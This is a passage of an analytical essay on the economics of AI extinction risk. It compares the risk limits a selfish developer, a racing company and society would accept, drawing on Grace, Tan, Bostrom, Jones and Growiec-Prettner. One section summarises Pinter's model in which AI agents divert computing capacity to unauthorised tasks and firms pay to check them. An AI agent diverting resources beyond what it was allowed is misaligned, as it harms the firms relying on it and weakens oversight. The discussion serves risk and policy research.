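| $1 trillion company, $10 million per life | 83,000 | 0.5% | 420 times |
| $1 trillion company, $10 million per life | 83,000 | 2.2% | 1,800 times |
| $1 trillion company, $10 million per life | 83,000 | 10% | 8,300 times |
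| One decision-maker's life | 8.3 billion | 0.022% | 1.8 million times |

Nordhaus's figure of 2.2 per cent is an average over many industries and decades, and a particular AI company could keep a much larger or smaller share of the value it creates. Competition pushes the share down. But a company that uses a slightly better model to win customers from a rival may earn billions while adding little new value, so its share of that value could be far above 2.2 per cent. Counting future people raises the world's loss from extinction, but it also raises the world's gain from AI if later generations inherit the benefits.

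The approximation fails when the possible gain is as large as the loss, which is plausible for a company that hopes to automate much of the world's work. Suppose success would make a $1 trillion company worth $11 trillion. Its gain is ten times its loss, so the approximation gives an impossible probability of 10. The exact formula gives 10 ÷ 11, so the company would accept an extinction risk of up to 91 per cent. At Nordhaus's share the world would gain $455 trillion, against a loss of $83 quadrillion, so its limit is about 0.5 per cent. The company's limit is therefore 167 times the world's, not 1,800 times, only because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. Gain divided by loss does give the exact odds of extinction that each would accept, which are 10 to 1 for the company and 1 to 183 for the world and differ by a factor of about 1,800.

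### Whether the developers' own deaths are enough

The 91 per cent limit applies to a board that counts only market value. Board members would die in an extinction too, and hardly anyone would accept a 91 per cent chance of dying for a higher share price. A natural objection is that they therefore already have enough reason to be careful.

The risk of dying gives developers a selfish reason to be careful, but that reason is no stronger than it would be if nobody else were in danger. A mountaineer may accept a 1 per cent chance of death to reach a summit. If the climb exposed everyone alive to the same risk, the mountaineer's selfish reasons for caution would be no stronger, but the expected number of deaths would rise from 0.01 to 83 million. Similarly, a founder who would accept a 1 per cent risk of death for wealth, fame or a place in history has no stronger selfish reason to refuse a 1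 per cent risk of human extinction.

Katja Grace gives a fuller reply in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), arguing that even people who care more than most about humanity's future can have good personal reasons to endanger it. In one of her examples, a person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. The person believes that such AI systems are gradually taking power away from humanity and cares a great deal about this. But hiring one AI lawyer adds very little to the problem, and the person is not willing to spend thousands of dollars more to avoid it.

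Her other example is closer to a developer's choice. Someone has to decide whether to deploy the largest model yet built. They think that models become a threat to humanity at some size, and that this one has a 1 per cent chance of having reached it. Calling off the project would badly damage their career, and they value humanity's future a lot, but not ten times as much as that career. If the gain from deploying is one career and the loss from extinction is ten, the break-even risk is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 per cent, so they go ahead. To stop at a risk of 1 per cent, they would have to value humanity's future at 99 careers.

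Grace adds that competition makes holding back look even less worthwhile. If another company is 90 per cent likely to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, holding back lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1. The person in the example would then have to value humanity's future at about 1,000 careers to justify holding back.

She also expects that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come decades after the decisions that caused it. This weakens the objection further, since a 65-year-old executive who expects to live another 20 years would lose nothing personally from an extinction 30 years from now.

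### Developers who care about other people

So far the developer has been purely selfish, which few people are. Suppose a decision-maker gives a stranger's life a weight *w*, compared with 1 for their own. With *N* people alive, extinction costs them the equivalent of 1 + *w* × (*N* − 1) of their own lives. The ratio between the full loss and the loss they count is

*N* ÷ (1 + *w* × (*N* − 1))

which is close to 1 ÷ *w* unless *w* is minute.

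| Weight on a stranger's life | Loss the decision-maker counts, in own lives | Ratio of the full loss to the loss they count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8.3 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 9.3 | 890 million |
| 1 in a million | 8,300 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 830 million | 10 |

If a developer values a stranger's life at a thousandth of their own, the world's loss from extinction is about 1,000 times the loss as the developer weighs it, not billions of times. The ratio is higher if future people also count but the developer cares only about people alive now. On the total view, with 16,000 future lives for each present life, it is about 16 million.

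The same person should also give some weight to what strangers would gain. A decision-maker who receives 0.022 per cent of the world's gain, and counts everyone else's gain at a thousandth, counts about 0.12 per cent of the total gain and 0.1 per cent of the loss. The highest extinction risk they would accept is then about 1.2 times the world's limit, compared with 1.8 million times for a selfish person in the same job. For a sole owner who gives strangers the same weight but receives the full 2.2 per cent, it is 23 times the world's limit.

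Such a weak concern for strangers can make extinction as bad for someone as losing millions of their own lives only if the concern grows in proportion to the number of people at risk. The person in Grace's second example puts a fixed value on humanity's future, and that value would probably not double if the population did. If people care about humanity in that way, extinction could be only as bad for them as losing a few of their own lives.

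### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow a race

In the break-even formula, the alternative to going ahead is that nothing happens. For a developer in a race, the alternative may be letting a rival go ahead. David Tan analyses this choice in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026).

Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence worth *V*. Deployment costs *I*, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each player loses *D*. The player who waits receives a share *S* of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

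Leader: (1 − *S*) × π × *V* − (1 − π) × *D* − *I*

Follower: *S* × π × *V* − (1 − π) × *D*

The term for the catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a player subtracts one from the other. Leading is better than following whenever

*V* > *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*) × π)

however large *D* is. A player who could choose in peace would deploy only if the leader's payoff were above zero, which requires a much larger prize:

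*V* > (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ ((1 − *S*) × π)

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". Within it, each player deploys despite expecting to lose from it, because they expect to lose even more if the rival deploys first. He gives a complicated condition for the region to exist, but his equations imply that any positive *D* is enough if the winner takes everything.

As an invented example, suppose the prize is worth $500 billion, deployment costs $100 billion, the system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing.

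| Loss to each player from a catastrophe | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | −$0.65 trillion | −$1 trillion | 0 |
| $100 trillion | −$9.65 trillion | −$10 trillion | 0 |

In both rows, a player is $0.35 trillion better off going first than following, so a catastrophe ten times as bad makes the race far more harmful without slowing it. With the smaller loss, a player with no competitors would wait until the prize was worth $1.2 trillion. If the world's loss is $83 quadrillion, the world should wait until the prize is worth about $9.2 quadrillion, or 73 years of world output, unless the system can be made safer first.

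The loss ratio does not affect this choice as long as the developer believes that a rival will impose the same risk anyway. Even a developer who counted all eight billion deaths in full would still deploy first, because it would expect the same risk if it waited.

The result depends mostly on that belief. The last column of the table is the best outcome for both players, but they cannot choose it if each expects the other to deploy. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two players decide beforehand whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan says his own model describes a race already under way, in which each player takes the rival's progress as given and responds to it. We would need evidence from outside both models to tell whether AI companies and governments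 are still at the stage before a race.

The result also requires the two systems to be equally dangerous. If a developer thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, it has an extra reason to go first, worth *D* multiplied by the difference between the two systems' probabilities of being safe. If *D* is $10 trillion and the developer puts those probabilities at 95 per cent for its own system and 90 per cent for its rival's, the extra reason is worth $500 billion, enough to justify deployment even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this the saviour premium and sees the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If rushing instead makes a developer's system more dangerous than the one its rival would deploy, *D* still doesn't cancel out, and a larger *D* is a reason to let the rival go first.

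Finally, the result depends on the winner getting most of the prize. If the follower received half, nobody would gain by going first. In the example with a $10 trillion loss, giving the follower about 48 per cent would be enough to delay deployment until it was good for both players together.

Tan's other remedy is a penalty on unsafe deployment. Since nobody could collect damages after an extinction, he proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. He puts the necessary deposit at 2*D* and accepts that no company or government could pay it. His equation for that sum assumes that the developer loses the deposit only if the system proves unsafe. If the developer forfeits it for any uncertified deployment, as his text describes, the same equations require only 2 × (1 − π) × *D*. In the example, this reduces the deposit from $20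 trillion to $2 trillion, still more than most AI companies are worth.

### Markets with many small firms

In Tan's race, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when players deploy. In Pinter's economy of many small firms, a larger shared loss of output lowers the income an investor can expect to keep, which can discourage investment.

Investment in AI capacity can still be too high in a one-sector economy, because of three effects that no individual investor takes into account. When all firms expand, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and gives AI agents less reason to do it. When agents divert more computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, they raise the probability of the common loss. A higher probability makes useful work even less rewarding, because the loss reduces firms' profits but not the agents' rewards for diversion. In Pinter's two-sector example, price changes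 outweigh these effects, so investment there can be too low.

In the model, if every firm spends more on checking its AI agents, demand for labour rises, and higher wages undo part of the improvement. Moving some money from AI capacity to checking can work better. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values for the one-sector economy, and their central answers implied little diversion and little extra danger from the common loss. These answers are weak evidence about real firms and no evidence about extinction.

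### What people now alive might gain

A selfish developer would accept too high a risk of extinction partly because it keeps a larger share of the gains than it bears of the losses. That imbalance would not exist if the main benefit of AI were a longer life for everybody. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers that possibility from the standpoint of people already alive. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than humans.

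He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. At about 0.07 per cent a year, that gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately, instead of never, then increases expected lifespan if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

so a risk of up to 97 per cent is acceptable. This is the break-even formula with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

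The first row below is his result, and the others make the same comparison with different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy of 1,400 years | 97% |
| The same, with less value in each extra year (risk aversion of 0.26) | 93% |
| The same, with later years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| Life expectancy of 60 years | 33% |
| Life expectancy of 60 years, with life twice as good | 67% |
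| Life expectancy of 1,400 years, but extinction also prevents 16,000 future lives of 80 years per person | 0.1% |

The second and third rows use values that Bostrom adopts elsewhere in the paper. A 3 per cent discount rate has a large effect because it makes centuries of extra life count for little. The risk aversion is mild. On its own, it implies that someone would accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death in return for doubling their remaining years if they survived. Bostrom thinks few people would accept a 50 per cent chance of death on those terms, so realistic risk aversion may be higher and the acceptable risk lower.

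If everyone receives the longer life, a developer's interests are close to those of other living people. The world would gain and lose about eight billion times as much as the developer, so the ratios cancel. The risk a person could accept would then depend more on age than on ownership. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, an elderly executive with 15 years left could rationally accept a 99 per cent risk of extinction, and a child with 80 years left a 94 per cent risk. If the technology added only 20 years, the limits would be 57 per cent for the executive and 20 per cent for the child.

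Bostrom then asks how long to delay the launch while safety research lowers the risk, rather than whether to launch now or never. If people have 40 years left on average, each has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during a year of waiting. If the risk from AI is 20 per cent, another year is worth it only if research would cut that risk by at least about 2 percentage points. In most of his cases the best delay is therefore less than ten years. The case for an early launch is stronger when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

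He expects progress to be fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he often recommends moving quickly until it exists and then pausing for a few months or years before deployment. He also lists ways a pause could do harm, such as by moving development into secret military programmes, and says his models do not imply particular policies.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes the paper on three grounds. It leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to make them central to the subject. It measures years and quality of life instead of what people want, and Haggstrom doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life. It also does not mention consent, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step.

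Bostrom states the first restriction in his subtitle and leaves the impersonal view for later work. But Haggstrom is right that this restriction determines the answer. Adding 16,000 future lives per person lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 to 0.1 per cent, a far larger change than any of the refinements to discounting or timing. The 0.1 per cent assumes that those lives would come about without superintelligence. If superintelligence would also protect humanity from other causes of extinction, as Bostrom expects, the gain and the acceptable risk would both be larger.

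### Economic growth as the gain

Higher incomes justify much less risk than longer lives do. Jones (2024) asks in *The AI Dilemma* how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth, and the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), sets out the calculation. In this calculation, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year of use. A year of life is worth about six times average yearly consumption, so another year of AI brings an expected loss worth 6 per cent of a year's consumption and a 10 per cent rise in consumption. Using AI remains worthwhile until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

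How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, and accept a total extinction risk of about 1 in 3. If γ is 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society should not start using the AI at either value of γ.

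In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single risk taken when AI is adopted. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. "Halved mortality" means that AI also raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and halved mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
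| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly raises the limit on acceptable risk, because there is a ceiling on the wellbeing that consumption can provide. Longer lives are not subject to that ceiling, and Jones notes that they are measured in the same units as the risk, since both are changes in the chance of being alive.

This model counts later generations at a discount. Discounting them less lowers the highest acceptable extinction risk for infinite consumption to 3.1 per cent when γ is 2, because the loss of those generations counts for more. But when mortality is halved, discounting them less raises the limit to 91 per cent, partly because the birth rate stays the same, so longer lives make the population grow ever larger. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent.

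Jones also points out that rich people should be less willing than poor people to risk their lives for higher consumption. With γ at 2, an average American would accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7 per cent for 10 per cent growth in their own consumption. For someone who spends ten times as much, a year of life is worth 69 years of their consumption, and the limit falls to about 0.14 per cent. A wealthy founder should therefore accept less risk for money than the public would, though power, fame or a much longer life could still tempt them. The calculation treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

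*The Economics of p(doom)* reports much lower limits. Growiec and Prettner compare a world that grows at 1.75 per cent a year with one in which AI takes control of the economy and either kills everyone at once or brings much faster growth. At 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent discount rate, the highest acceptable risk is 45 per cent if γ is 1, but only 0.28 per cent if γ is 1.5 and about 0.001 per cent if γ is 2. (In their discussion of the middle case they write 0.0028 per cent, which does not match their own table.)

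Growiec and Prettner get different limits from Jones mostly because they value life more highly. All three of their results are consistent with a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum for survival. Under their formula for wellbeing, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption if γ is 1.5, and 47,000 years if γ is 2. Jones uses six years, based on what Americans pay for safety. The last column below recalculates Growiec and Prettner's limits with Jones's figure.

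| γ | Value of a year of life in their results, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk in their results | Highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

The corrected limit of 8 per cent is close to the 4.9 per cent that Jones finds for γ of 2 and slower growth. The near-zero limits are therefore poor evidence that society should refuse almost any risk, at least if the welfare of later generations is discounted.

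Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI system that serves people well at first but is certain to cause extinction later. Society should accept such a system only if extinction is at least 196 years away when γ is 1.5, or at least 42 years away when γ is 1. They suspect the choice may fall to a few people, such as the heads of leading AI companies, whose past success suggests they are less averse to risk than most. In the corrected column, a decision-maker with γ of 1 would accept about seven times as much risk as one with γ of 2, even if both counted everyone's losses in full.
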